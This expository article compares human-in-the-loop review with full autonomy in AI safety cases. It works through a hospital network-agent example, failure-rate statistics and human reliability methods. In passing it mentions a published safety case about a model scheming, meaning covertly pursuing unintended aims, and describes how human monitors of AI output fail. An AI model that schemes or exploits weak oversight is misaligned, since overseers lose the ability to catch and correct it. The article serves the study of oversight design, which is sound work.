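# Human Oversight or Full Autonomy: Comparing Their Predictability in AI Safety Cases

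## Safety cases, human oversight and the question of predictability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written safety cases to justify putting a system into service, and some AI developers now refer to them in their safety policies. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence, such as a test result or an operating record, establishes a fact. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim.

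A hospital group might use an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to maintain its computer network. Several hundred times a week, the agent proposes an action, such as installing an update, restarting a server or closing an account. A reviewer, a network engineer on shift, reads each proposal and approves or rejects it. Approved actions run immediately, and a bad one can cut a ward off from its patient records. The safety case might claim that the agent's actions will cut off a ward no more than once in two years. The evidence might be tests of the agent on past maintenance jobs and the reviewer's log. The argument would be that the agent is seldom wrong, and that the reviewer stops the action when it is. The claim about the reviewer needs evidence as much as the claim about the agent does.

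Older safety cases rested on a fixed specification. Engineers knew what each part should do, the same input gave the same output, and the justification held until the next design change. Lee and colleagues explain that most of this no longer holds for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, its behaviour changes with the wording of a request, and an outside supplier may update it without notice, which can leave a hospital with test results for a model it no longer runs. A human reviewer looks attractive in these conditions because a person can judge each action when it occurs, whichever model produced it.

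### Who can stop an action

The hospital has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect. If the hospital instead let the agent act by itself while the engineer watched a live feed and could intervene, it would have a human on the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement called real-time oversight, in which people monitor a system continuously and can halt, modify or override an output before it does harm. Under fully autonomous control, no person can change an individual decision before it takes effect.

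The effect of a human lapse depends on the oversight arrangement. If the engineer falls asleep while in the loop, proposals pile up and nothing on the network changes, which does harm only if something urgent is waiting. If the same thing happens while the engineer is on the loop, every action goes ahead.

People can still oversee a fully autonomous system. Gaube and colleagues also describe systemic oversight, in which people monitor performance over many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. The hospital could drop the reviewer and keep a monthly audit. Engineers could then no longer stop an individual action before it harmed a ward, but the audit might lower the failure rate the following month.

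One system can also combine human control with autonomy. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend letting low-risk actions run automatically, requiring a person's explicit confirmation for medium-risk actions, and requiring independent verification for high-risk actions. An assessor of such a system has to compare human control with autonomy separately for each class of action.

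### The reviewer as a component that fails

Safety cases usually treat a human check as something that can only reduce risk. The reasoning is that the reviewer removes some of the AI's errors, so fewer remain. This holds only if the reviewer never makes things worse.

Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 10 would cut off a ward. The reviewer stops 7 of those 10 but also rejects or alters some of the 990 good proposals, and 8 of these interventions cut off a ward, for instance by blocking an urgent repair. The hospital ends up with 11 failures, compared with 10 if the agent had acted alone. If only 2 interventions had cut off a ward, there would have been 5 failures, half as many as without the reviewer. At the highest standard of oversight set by Gaube and colleagues, the person intervenes on wrong outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that the person and AI together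 do better than either would alone.

To tell which of these two hospitals is the real one, we have to estimate how often the reviewer fails. Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for finding the ways people can fail at a task and estimating how often they do. Early HRA methods extended the risk assessment of industrial plants, assigning failure probabilities to operators much as to pumps. The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at a defined task on one demand, which is one occasion when the person or the system has to act correctly. For the hospital reviewer, each proposal on the screen is a demand.

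Even careful authors leave this estimate out. Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case in 2025 arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that people working under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found little support for this step beyond a short analogy with human employees. Their counter-examples include an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, which involved no concealment. It sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

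Barrett and colleagues also objected that the safety case did not adequately specify how the oversight would work in practice, and that an AI may produce more output than people can realistically review. But they praised the case as unusually explicit about its own weak points, which also made it easier to criticize. They could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research.

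The omission is easier to understand because the field sets few numerical targets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, observes that AI developers' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Without a target for the whole system, nobody has to work out the reviewer's share of it.

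### What "predictable" can mean

Whether the hospital's outcomes would be more predictable with or without the reviewer may depend on what "predictable" means. People use the word for at least three properties: a low failure rate, little variation between occasions, and a failure rate that is well known.

A commuter can get to work in three ways. According to years of records, the bus is late one morning in ten, regardless of the weekday, driver or weather. A neighbour who offers a lift has been late only one morning in twenty over years of experience, but always after a night shift. The neighbour works a night shift before one morning in ten and is late on half of those mornings. A new tram line opened three weeks ago and has been on time on all fifteen working mornings since.

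The neighbour fails less often than the bus but varies more. If the commuter has an exam on a morning after a night shift, the bus is the better choice despite its worse average. The tram has the best record of the three, but the commuter knows least about it. A tram that runs late on 18 percent of mornings would still have about a one in twenty chance of being on time fifteen mornings in a row.

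The hospital could face the same conflicts. A reviewer may lower the average failure rate but make outcomes less consistent if day staff catch nearly every bad action and night staff catch few. Without the reviewer, the system may be more consistent but fail more often. The hospital may also have years of records on its engineers but only a few weeks of experience with the current model, or good test data on the model but no record of what its engineers miss. Collecting more data will reduce uncertainty about a failure rate, but it will not help night staff catch more bad actions.

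AI agents can also improve their average performance without becoming steadier to the same degree. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), running each task several times and scoring consistency separately from accuracy. An agent that fails a task on every run gets full marks for consistency of outcome, as does one that always succeeds, while an agent that succeeds on half its runs gets none. Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved far less than accuracy. Two benchmarks cannot represent every use, but the result shows that a higher average score does not prove steadier behaviour.

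Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" in another sense, for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. When the match is good, the agent succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks to which it assigns 80 percent confidence. Accurate confidence scores would help the hospital reviewer decide which proposals to check closely. Having them is different from knowing the failure rate, since an agent can report its confidence accurately and still fail often, and a long, well-documented record can establish the failure rate of an agent whose confidence scores are useless.

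### Keeping the reviewer or removing the reviewer

People who want to keep the reviewer start from the failures that nobody planned for. Bengio and colleagues report that even developers often cannot anticipate how a general-purpose model will fail or demonstrate that a given failure will not occur. In their assessment, no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. Testers can only test for what they have thought of. The hospital engineer may know that a surgeon is operating tonight in a theatre that depends on the server due for a restart, a fact that no test set will have contained. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Its tasks, they write, include spotting malicious manipulation and judging whether an outcome is fair, neither of which can easily be reduced to a test score.

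Patients, managers and courts can also hold the reviewer responsible for the decision. This is partly why human control appeals to legislators, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

The opposite position is based on how human reviewers behave. They tire, differ from one another, and show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking. Their skills can also fade. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. A reviewer's failure rate when a system launches may therefore be a poor guide to their failure rate a year later.

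Organisations add to the problem. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that a company can keep nominal human oversight but lose the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations, because its reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. Gaube and colleagues regard the illusion of control as the most critical danger of badly designed oversight, because people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A reviewer in that position may be worse than no reviewer if managers relax other protections because they believe someone is checking.

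*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build, defend and test software, proposes a test for such cases. If a machine is known to make errors and its operator never overrides it, the operator is not reviewing. The test is fair only if the operator has seen enough proposals. If the hospital's agent errs once in 1,000 proposals and the reviewer has seen 200, there is about a four in five chance that none of them contained an error. The paper also proposes planting known faults among the proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches, which works even when the machine's own errors are rare.

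Bengio and colleagues present both positions in one paragraph. They say it is important to design AI agents that work in cooperation with humans where incorrect decisions can do significant harm, such as in finance, healthcare and policing. They also say that a human in the loop is often impractical because some decisions come too fast for a person, and they warn that human bias and error can amplify risk as errors compound. In the hospital, a reviewer who misreads the situation might approve a bad restart and then reject the agent's proposals to repair it. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and the paragraph gives no error rate for the person or the AI, so someone writing a safety case cannot tell from it whether human involvement would reduce or increase risk in a particular system.

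The value of the check depends largely on whether the reviewer can see what the AI misses. If the engineer knows tonight's operating list and the agent does not, the two will tend to make mistakes on different actions, so the check is valuable. It may add little except delay if the engineer judges each proposal from the agent's own summary, because a mistake in the summary can mislead the engineer too. Which case applies depends on the task and the information on the reviewer's screen, so it cannot be settled by general arguments about people and machines.

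A hospital may want a named person to answer for every action, even if that person prevents no failures. Accountability can be a good reason to keep the reviewer, but it should appear in the safety case as a separate reason, not as a reduction in risk.

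## Specifying the two arrangements and choosing the measure

To compare human control with autonomy, an assessor has to describe two arrangements that differ only in whether a person can change an individual decision. The AI, the task, the demands and the harm that counts as a failure must be the same in both. If the hospital compared last year's agent under review with this year's agent acting alone, any improvement in the model would look like a benefit of removing the reviewer. If engineers reviewed changes to the intensive care network while the agent restarted office printers by itself, the agent might look safer without review only because its mistakes with printers did less damage.

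The number of actions can also differ between the two arrangements. A reviewer may limit the agent to 300 actions a week when it could take 600 alone. At the same failure rate per action, the agent would then have twice as many failures a year without the reviewer. The hospital's target covers two years, so its safety case needs both the failure rate per action and the number of actions.

Engineers who remove a reviewer may add something else, such as software that undoes an action when a ward loses its connection. Comparing the reviewed agent with the unreviewed agent with this software shows which arrangement is safer, but not how much the reviewer contributes, because the hospital could run the software and keep the reviewer. Isolating the reviewer's effect requires the software in both arrangements or in neither.

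### What the reviewer sees, may do and has time for

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for describing an oversight arrangement. One part covers the task, the AI, the people who use it and their organisation. Another covers what the overseers monitor, what tools and authority they have, and how they decide and intervene. The researchers tried the template on four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two designated overseers would take responsibility. An assessor can fill in the first part once and write two versions of the second, with and without the person who can change individual decisions.

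For the hospital, "an engineer reviews each action" is too vague to be given an error rate. A usable description might say that the engineer sees the proposed command, the agent's reason for it and the wards connected to the server, but not the operating schedule. The engineer can approve or reject the command but cannot edit it. Each command waits until someone answers it, and on a busy shift the engineer has about 40 seconds for each.

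The restriction on editing is important. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies oversight arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation. It models the system as a machine that sends queries to an outside source, here a person, and continues with whatever answer it receives. A query is a "real query" if the answer can change which outputs are possible, and the power to halt the machine does not count as such a change.

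This gives three kinds of arrangement. Trivial monitoring has no real queries, so the person can only let the machine run or stop it. Endpoint action has exactly one query, and the person's answer becomes the output. Involved interaction has several, with no limit set in advance. With a route planner, accepting or refusing a single suggested route is trivial monitoring, and choosing from several routes is an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver might start with "I want to visit my sibling", answer a series of questions and get advice to take the train.

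This classification counts a hospital reviewer who can only approve or reject as doing trivial monitoring, even though nothing runs without their consent. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, but stopping a wrong action does not produce the right one. If one server is failing and the agent proposes to restart a different one, rejecting the proposal leaves the first server failing. An engineer who can edit the command can repair the right server, but can also type a damaging command that the agent would never have proposed. An error rate measured for someone who can only approve or reject is therefore poor evidence about someone who can edit, and vice versa.

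Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it draws on more human knowledge and exposes more of the machine's intermediate steps. Their argument is theoretical, and they acknowledge that long exchanges can tire people and make it harder to say who caused a failure. They also point out that people, unlike abstract question-answerers, can't practically choose from a list of about a million options, though they can answer twenty yes-or-no questions that carry the same information.

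A person with authority to intervene also needs enough time to use it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while an employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over if needed. According to the accident record that Chiodo and colleagues summarise, the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but did not warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. A driver watching the road might have had time to brake, but one who relied on the warning had almost none. Chiodo and colleagues class this arrangement as trivial monitoring, although a driver who takes the wheel can steer as well as stop. A safety case should therefore list the controls the person actually has as well as the category of oversight.

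### The event tree and the human failure events

Reliability engineers use event trees, diagrams that branch wherever events can go more than one way. *PSA Integration*, an undated page of notes on nuclear safety assessment, presents a tree for AI advice that branches first on whether the AI is right and then on whether the human follows or overrides it. The table applies this tree to the earlier example in which the reviewer raised the number of failures from 10 to 11 in 1,000 proposals. It assumes that the reviewer can edit commands and overrides 40 good proposals.

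| Agent's proposal | Reviewer's response | Number of proposals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 950 | No failure |
| Right | Overrides | 40 | 8 failures, 32 harmless delays |
| Wrong | Follows | 3 | 3 failures |
| Wrong | Overrides | 7 | No failure |

Three rates describe the tree. The AI error probability (*a*) is the probability that the AI's output on one demand would cause a failure if nobody changed it, here 10 in 1,000. The miss rate (*m*) is the probability that the human reviewer lets a wrong output through, here 3 in 10. The harmful override rate (*w*) is the probability that the reviewer turns a correct output into a failure, here 8 in 990. Without the reviewer, only the first branching remains, so the failure rate is *a*.

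*PSA Integration* counts every override of a wrong output as a success, which can overstate how often oversight works. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered questions on which an AI had low confidence. Those who rejected a wrong AI suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9 percent of the time. In the hospital, an engineer may likewise replace a bad command with another bad one. The simplest remedy is to count failed corrections as misses, because the ward loses its records either way.

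The miss rate also depends on which cases it covers. In the same experiment, people adopted 77 percent of the AI's right suggestions and 61 percent of its wrong ones. People appeared much more vigilant in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026). Across ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, they kept their own judgement 80 percent of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed with them. But the 80 percent figure excludes every case in which the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, and a miss rate has to include those cases. People in these datasets also adopted the AI's advice in only 34 percent of the disagreements in which the AI was right, so some of their apparent vigilance was reluctance to change their minds.

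In human reliability analysis, a human failure event is a failed human action defined precisely enough to estimate its probability. The events listed in *Human Reliability Analysis*, another page of the same notes, include following an incorrect AI, overriding a correct one and failing to notice information that the AI has invented. The last is one way of following an incorrect AI, so it needs no separate branch. According to the page, all error probabilities for AI-assisted nuclear operations are illustrative so far, because nobody has measured them with language-model advisers.

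A person can also make the right decision too late. In its 2022 guide to the IDHEAS-ECA method, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires analysts to state the time available for an action and the time needed. They estimate the probability of failure from errors in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting (*Pc*) and the probability of failure from running out of time (*Pt*). The overall human error probability is 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*).

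Suppose a hospital engineer on the loop has 60 seconds to stop a bad action and needs 40 on average. If the time required follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 seconds, the engineer will be late about 9 percent of the time, even though the average leaves 20 seconds to spare. With a 2 percent chance of misjudging the action, the overall error probability is about 11 percent. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) warns that a single figure for the time required can hide variation between crews and conditions.

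Late responses fit into the tree's existing branches, but the right branch depends on the arrangement. A late stop by an engineer on the loop counts as a miss, while late approval of an urgent repair by an engineer in the loop counts as a harmful override, because the proposal was correct but a failure still followed.

One weakness in the display can cause opposite errors. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) propose listing each point where information passes between person and machine and tracing the effects of a failure there. Their hypothetical example is an AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. A controller who cannot understand a recommendation in time may ignore it or accept it anyway, and after several such experiences may stop reading the recommendations at all.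 Ignoring the system increases overrides of correct outputs, while blind acceptance increases misses.

Reviewers can usually miss fewer errors by wrongly changing more correct items, and vice versa. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats checking as signal detection, the task of telling real signals from noise, and warns that a test that scores only caught errors rewards reviewers for being suspicious. It measures how well a reviewer tells errors from correct items as *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*FA*), where *H* is the share of errors caught, *FA* is the share of correct items changed, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve.

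The hospital reviewer catches 70 percent of bad proposals and overrides about 4 percent of good ones, which gives a *d′* of about 2.3. If the reviewer became more suspicious but no better at telling good from bad, catching 90 percent of bad proposals would mean overriding about 160 good ones, up from 40. If one in five of those overrides caused a failure, as before, total failures would rise from 11 to about 33, even though a safety case that reported only the catch rate would show an improvement.

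### One decision and many decisions

If a failure is scored as 1 and a success as 0, a decision that fails with probability *p* has a variance, or average squared distance from the mean, of *p*(1 − *p*). The mean is *p*, so reporting the variance as well adds no information. As long as *p* is below one half for both arrangements, the one that fails less often also has the lower variance. Uncertainty about the failure rate doesn't change this variance if the average rate stays the same. If the rate is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, the next decision has a 0.01 chance of failing, just as it would if the rate were known to be 0.01.

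Groups of decisions can vary more than this. Suppose that *n* decisions share a failure rate *P*, which is uncertain and has mean *p*. For any given *P*, the number of failures has variance *nP*(1 − *P*). Averaged over the possible values of *P*, this comes to *np*(1 − *p*) − *n*Var(*P*). The expected number of failures, *nP*, also varies, which adds *n*²Var(*P*). The total is

variance of the failure count = *np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*n* − 1)Var(*P*).

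The first term is the variation that chance would produce if the rate were known. The second comes from the shared rate. It is zero for a single decision and grows roughly with the square of the number of decisions.

If one model makes all 1,000 decisions, the same failure rate applies to every decision. An equal chance that this rate is 0.001 or 0.019 gives it a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.009. The variance of the failure count is 9.9 + 80.9 = 90.8, so its standard deviation is about 9.5. The hospital expects ten failures but will probably see either about one or about nineteen.

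If 100 independent reviewers take ten decisions each, and each reviewer is equally likely to be careful (an error rate of 0.001) or careless (0.019), each group of ten decisions contributes a variance of about 0.106 to the number of errors. The total variance is 10.6 and the standard deviation is about 3.3, only slightly above the 3.1 expected from chance alone. The increase is small because careful reviewers offset careless ones, which cannot happen with a fault in the shared model because it affects every decision.

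The size of this advantage depends on the number of reviewers and on how much the hospital knows about the model. With only four reviewers, each making 250 decisions, the reviewers' standard deviation would be about 5.5. Most of the model's larger spread comes from uncertainty about its rate, which is fixed but unknown. Testing can reduce that uncertainty. If tests established that the rate was 0.01, the model's standard deviation would fall to 3.1, slightly below that of the 100 reviewers.

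### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) makes a version of this argument about scientific peer review. It argues that human reviewers' biases are spread over many people and partly cancel out, while AI errors are correlated. It concedes that human review is erratic. In experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, other reviewers would have decided differently on about half the accepted papers. Averaging may make the quality of the whole programme more stable, but it does little to protect an individual author from a wrong rejection.

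The calculation with 100 reviewers assumes that their failure rates are independent. But hospital engineers may have taken the same course, and they may work under the same pressure to clear the queue and read the same AI-written summaries. If their failure rates had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the failure count would rise from 3.3 to about 7.1. With a correlation of 1, it would be 9.5, the same as for the single model.

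People's mistakes overlap even when they work separately. Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judged each case independently and a second person broke any tie. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the AI only 47 percent of the time, evidently because some cases are hard for both people and AI.

There is less evidence that AI advice makes people more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors. Spiro looked for signs that AI models' biases had spread to a forecasting community after ChatGPT's launch, and found no significant effect beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it is weak evidence that the forecasters remained independent.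 A cancer-diagnosis experiment described in *Tool and Trainer* (2025) suggests the opposite effect. People who had AI help on the first 15 cases shared fewer mistakes on the next 15, which they did without help, than people who had never had it.

Shared uncertainty can also raise the average failure rate when a system has a backup. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a guide to using probabilistic risk assessment at nuclear plants, gives the example of a system that fails only if two valves both fail to open. Engineers estimate both valves' failure probabilities from the same data, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for both. Treating the two probabilities as independent understates the mean probability of system failure by a factor of 2.7 and its variance by a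 factor of about 51.

A hospital that required two engineers to approve each action could make the same mistake. Suppose the engineers' miss rate is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, and is the same for both. The hospital might square the average rate, 0.3, and conclude that both will miss a bad action 9 percent of the time. The correct figure is 13 percent, the average of 1 percent (0.1 squared) and 25 percent (0.5 squared), even if the engineers' misses are otherwise unrelated.

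### Which measure to report

The mean failure rate is the natural measure when the safety case has a numerical target and the failures in both arrangements are equally serious. Drouin and colleagues recommend comparing means with the NRC's acceptance guidelines, most of which refer to mean values. The mean also reflects some of the uncertainty, because a small chance of a very high rate raises it. In typical nuclear assessments, the mean lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the estimated distribution. Drouin and colleagues caution that a single number still leaves out much of the information in the distribution.

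A safety case should also report the spread between groups if some people will always depend on the same reviewer or shift. A patient admitted at night doesn't benefit from how vigilant the day staff are. The spread also matters when failures that happen together do more harm than the same number distributed over a year. A hospital may have enough spare staff to run one ward on paper records, but not ten at once.

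An interval on the rate is most useful when the hospital knows much more about one arrangement than the other. Suppose the plausible range is 0.8 to 1.2 percent for the reviewed system and 0.1 to 3 percent for the agent alone. More testing of the agent could then reverse the decision, which the hospital could not tell from the two means alone. *PSA Integration* recommends pessimistic values for AI reliability when deciding whether to add an AI adviser. When the decision is whether to keep a human reviewer, however, a pessimistic value favours the reviewer because it assumes more errors for them to catch, so the assessor should test low AI error rates as well as high ones.

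Some harms are so severe that the hospital needs to know how bad a failure could be, however rare it is. *Hazard Severity*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, defines severity as the worst credible consequence if no protection intervenes. A reviewer who only makes a harmful action less likely does not change its severity. The reviewer can also create hazards that the agent alone would not, such as blocking an urgent repair, and these need their own severity ratings. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide the failures of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. Severity alone cannot settle the comparison, because it does not measure how often each arrangement would let the worst credible case happen.

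The hospital should choose its measures before it sees any results. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping reliability measures separate and setting a minimum acceptable result for each before the test runs begin. Otherwise, a manager who wants to keep or remove the human reviewer can cite either the mean or the worst case, whichever supports that choice.

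## Estimating human error from reliability data

The hospital needs two human error probabilities for its reviewer, the miss rate and the harmful override rate. The best evidence for both would be a record of its own engineers working with this agent, but a hospital that has not yet used the agent has no such record. Its safety case has to start from data on other people's errors. An analyst finds tasks similar to the reviewer's, looks up how often people fail at them, and adjusts for the differences.

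### From a task to a number

In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report on human error data for the NRC, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra write that about fifty human reliability analysis (HRA) methods exist worldwide. Most methods break down the task, identify the errors, rate the conditions and calculate a probability of error, in that order.

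The hospital reviewer reads a proposal, works out what it would do to the wards, decides, and clicks a button. An analyst could treat these steps as four tasks or as one. The NRC's guide to IDHEAS-ECA advises defining as few tasks as possible and splitting them only where the conditions differ, because a long list of small steps tends to obscure the conditions the person works in. The reviewer does everything at one screen, so a single task is enough.

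To identify the errors, the guide sorts mental work into five functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution and coordination between teams. A reviewer who misreads the name of a server fails at detection. One who reads it correctly but does not realise that the server supports intensive care fails at understanding. One who realises this but approves anyway because the queue is long fails at decisionmaking, and one who means to reject but clicks "approve" fails at action execution. Coordination between teams does not apply to a reviewer working alone. The analyst assigns a failure to a function only if the earlier functions succeeded, to avoid counting one mistake twice.

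Next, the analyst rates the performance-shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower a human error probability. IDHEAS-ECA has 20, covering the surroundings, the equipment, the staff and the task. Discomfort, such as heat in a control room, affects the result only if it causes more errors.

Harmful overrides need a separate analysis because different conditions may produce them. A reviewer is more likely to approve when the queue is long and to refuse the day after an outage. The analyst also has to estimate how many wrong refusals do harm, as 8 of the 40 did in the earlier example.

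### THERP, HEART and SPAR-H

Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann published the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) for the NRC in 1983. Its handbook lists nominal probabilities, meaning those for ordinary conditions, of small errors such as misreading a meter or skipping a step in a procedure. The analyst looks up the probability for each action, adjusts it for stress and experience, and combines the results, using dependence formulas where one error makes another more likely.

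One of the tables gives error probabilities for people who check other people's work. In a routine check, a checker misses an error with probability 0.1 when following written materials and 0.2 without them. If the check requires active participation, such as taking a special measurement, the probability falls to 0.01. For the hospital reviewer, this suggests a miss rate of 0.1 with a checklist and 0.2 without.

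THERP treats these figures as medians and gives each an error factor. Multiplying the median by this factor gives the 95th percentile, and dividing by it gives the 5th. For routine checking, the median is 0.1 and the error factor is 5, so the range is 0.02 to 0.5. THERP assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, and this gives a mean of about 0.16. A safety case with a target for the mean failure rate should therefore use 0.16 rather than 0.1.

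THERP is detailed enough that a critic can find the table entry behind each number and argue that another entry fits better. But it is old, and *The EMBRACE Methodology for Human Reliability Analysis* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) objects that methods of its generation rely on data from analogue control rooms and on the analyst's subjective judgement. A THERP checker might verify whether a valve is open or shut, whereas the hospital reviewer has to predict what a command will do to a network.

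Jeremy Williams developed the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) in the 1980s as a faster alternative. The analyst chooses one of a few generic tasks, each with its own error probability, and then picks from a list of error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier *E*, and the analyst judges what proportion *A* of its full effect is present. The formula is

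HEP = generic value × [(*E*₁ − 1)*A*₁ + 1] × [(*E*₂ − 1)*A*₂ + 1] × …

Reviewing proposals might count as a routine, highly practised, rapid task, which has a generic error probability of 0.02. Nobody checks the reviewer's decisions, and the analyst may judge this condition fully present and apply its maximum multiplier of 3. The screen also does not show clearly how the servers and wards fit together. This condition has a maximum multiplier of 8, which falls to (8 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 2.4 at a proportion of 0.2. The estimated error probability is then 0.02 × 3 × 2.4, or about 0.14.

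HEART makes it easy to see how much a change would lower the estimated error probability. Hiring an independent second checker would remove the multiplier of 3 and bring the estimate down to about 0.05. But nobody measures the proportions, and an analyst who put the screen's effect at 0.5 would get 0.27.

Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which US regulators and nuclear companies use widely. It divides work into diagnosis, which has a nominal error probability of 0.01, and action, which has one of 0.001. The analyst rates eight performance-shaping factors and multiplies the nominal probability by the multiplier for each rating.

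The hospital reviewer's main task is diagnosis. The operating schedule is on another system and can't be seen from the screen where the engineer approves commands. This fits the rating "poor" for the human-machine interface, which carries a multiplier of 10. The network's moderate complexity carries a multiplier of 2. On a quiet shift, with everything else nominal, the probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2, and the click adds 0.001 to the total probability of error.

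On a busy shift, high stress contributes another multiplier of 2. SPAR-H applies a correction once three or more factors are negative, because multiplying several bad conditions can produce a probability above 1. With a nominal value *N* and a product of multipliers *M*, the formula becomes

HEP = *N* × *M* / [*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1].

Here *M* is 40, so the estimate is 0.4/1.39, or about 0.29, compared with 0.4 from plain multiplication. If the analyst rated the display "missing or misleading", with a multiplier of 50, *M* would be 200. Plain multiplication would then give 2, which is not a valid probability, while the corrected formula would give about 0.67.

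Because the correction applies only when at least three factors are negative, adding a negative factor can lower the estimate. With the worse display rating and a quiet shift, only two factors are negative, so the uncorrected estimate is 0.01 × 50 × 2 = 1. On a busy shift, stress becomes the third negative factor, which triggers the correction and lowers the estimate to 0.67. An analyst can avoid this by using the corrected formula in both cases, which gives 0.50 for the quiet shift and 0.67 for the busy one.

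SPAR-H is quick, and choosing from its short list of ratings leaves less room for invention than setting HEART's proportions. Its nominal value for actions is based on slips in simple operations such as pressing a button or turning a dial. In 2007, Boring and Blackman, two researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, traced most of its multipliers back to THERP. If THERP and SPAR-H agree about the hospital reviewer, that is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

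### IDHEAS-ECA

IDHEAS-ECA calculates a separate error probability for each mental function. Three factors set a base value: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 factors have weights, and a weight of 2 means that people make twice as many errors under that condition. The formula for each function is

error probability = base value × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] / *R*,

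where *R* is a recovery factor that stays at 1 unless something specific would lead the person to notice and correct the error in time. Because the method adds the effects of the weights, two weights of 2 triple the error probability, where SPAR-H would multiply it by four.

Suppose the reviewer works a quiet shift alone and has to open a second window to see which wards depend on a server. Having to open the second window has a weight of 1.5 for detection and 2 for understanding. A network whose behaviour is hard to predict adds another weight of 2 for understanding, and the lack of a second person to check has a weight of 1.1 for every function. The table uses the guide's base values.

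| Function | Condition behind the base value | Base value | Combined weight | Error probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Needs sustained attention | 0.001 | 1.6 | 0.0016 |
| Understanding | A small part of the key information is missing | 0.05 | 3.1 | 0.155 |
| Decisionmaking | None | 0.001 | 1.1 | 0.0011 |
| Execution | None | 0.0001 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |

The probability that at least one function fails is about 0.16. Nearly all of this risk comes from failures of understanding, so showing the operating schedule on the screen could remove most of it, while enlarging the "reject" button would barely reduce it. If the operator had complete information and nothing else changed, the base value for understanding would fall to 0.001, the lowest the method allows for that function, and the total probability of failure would fall to about 0.006.

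With a reviewer in the loop, the calculated probability of running out of time adds nothing to the miss rate, because a bad proposal cannot proceed until someone answers it. Haste can still cause misses, but in IDHEAS-ECA time pressure is a performance-shaping factor, separate from the calculation of whether time runs out.

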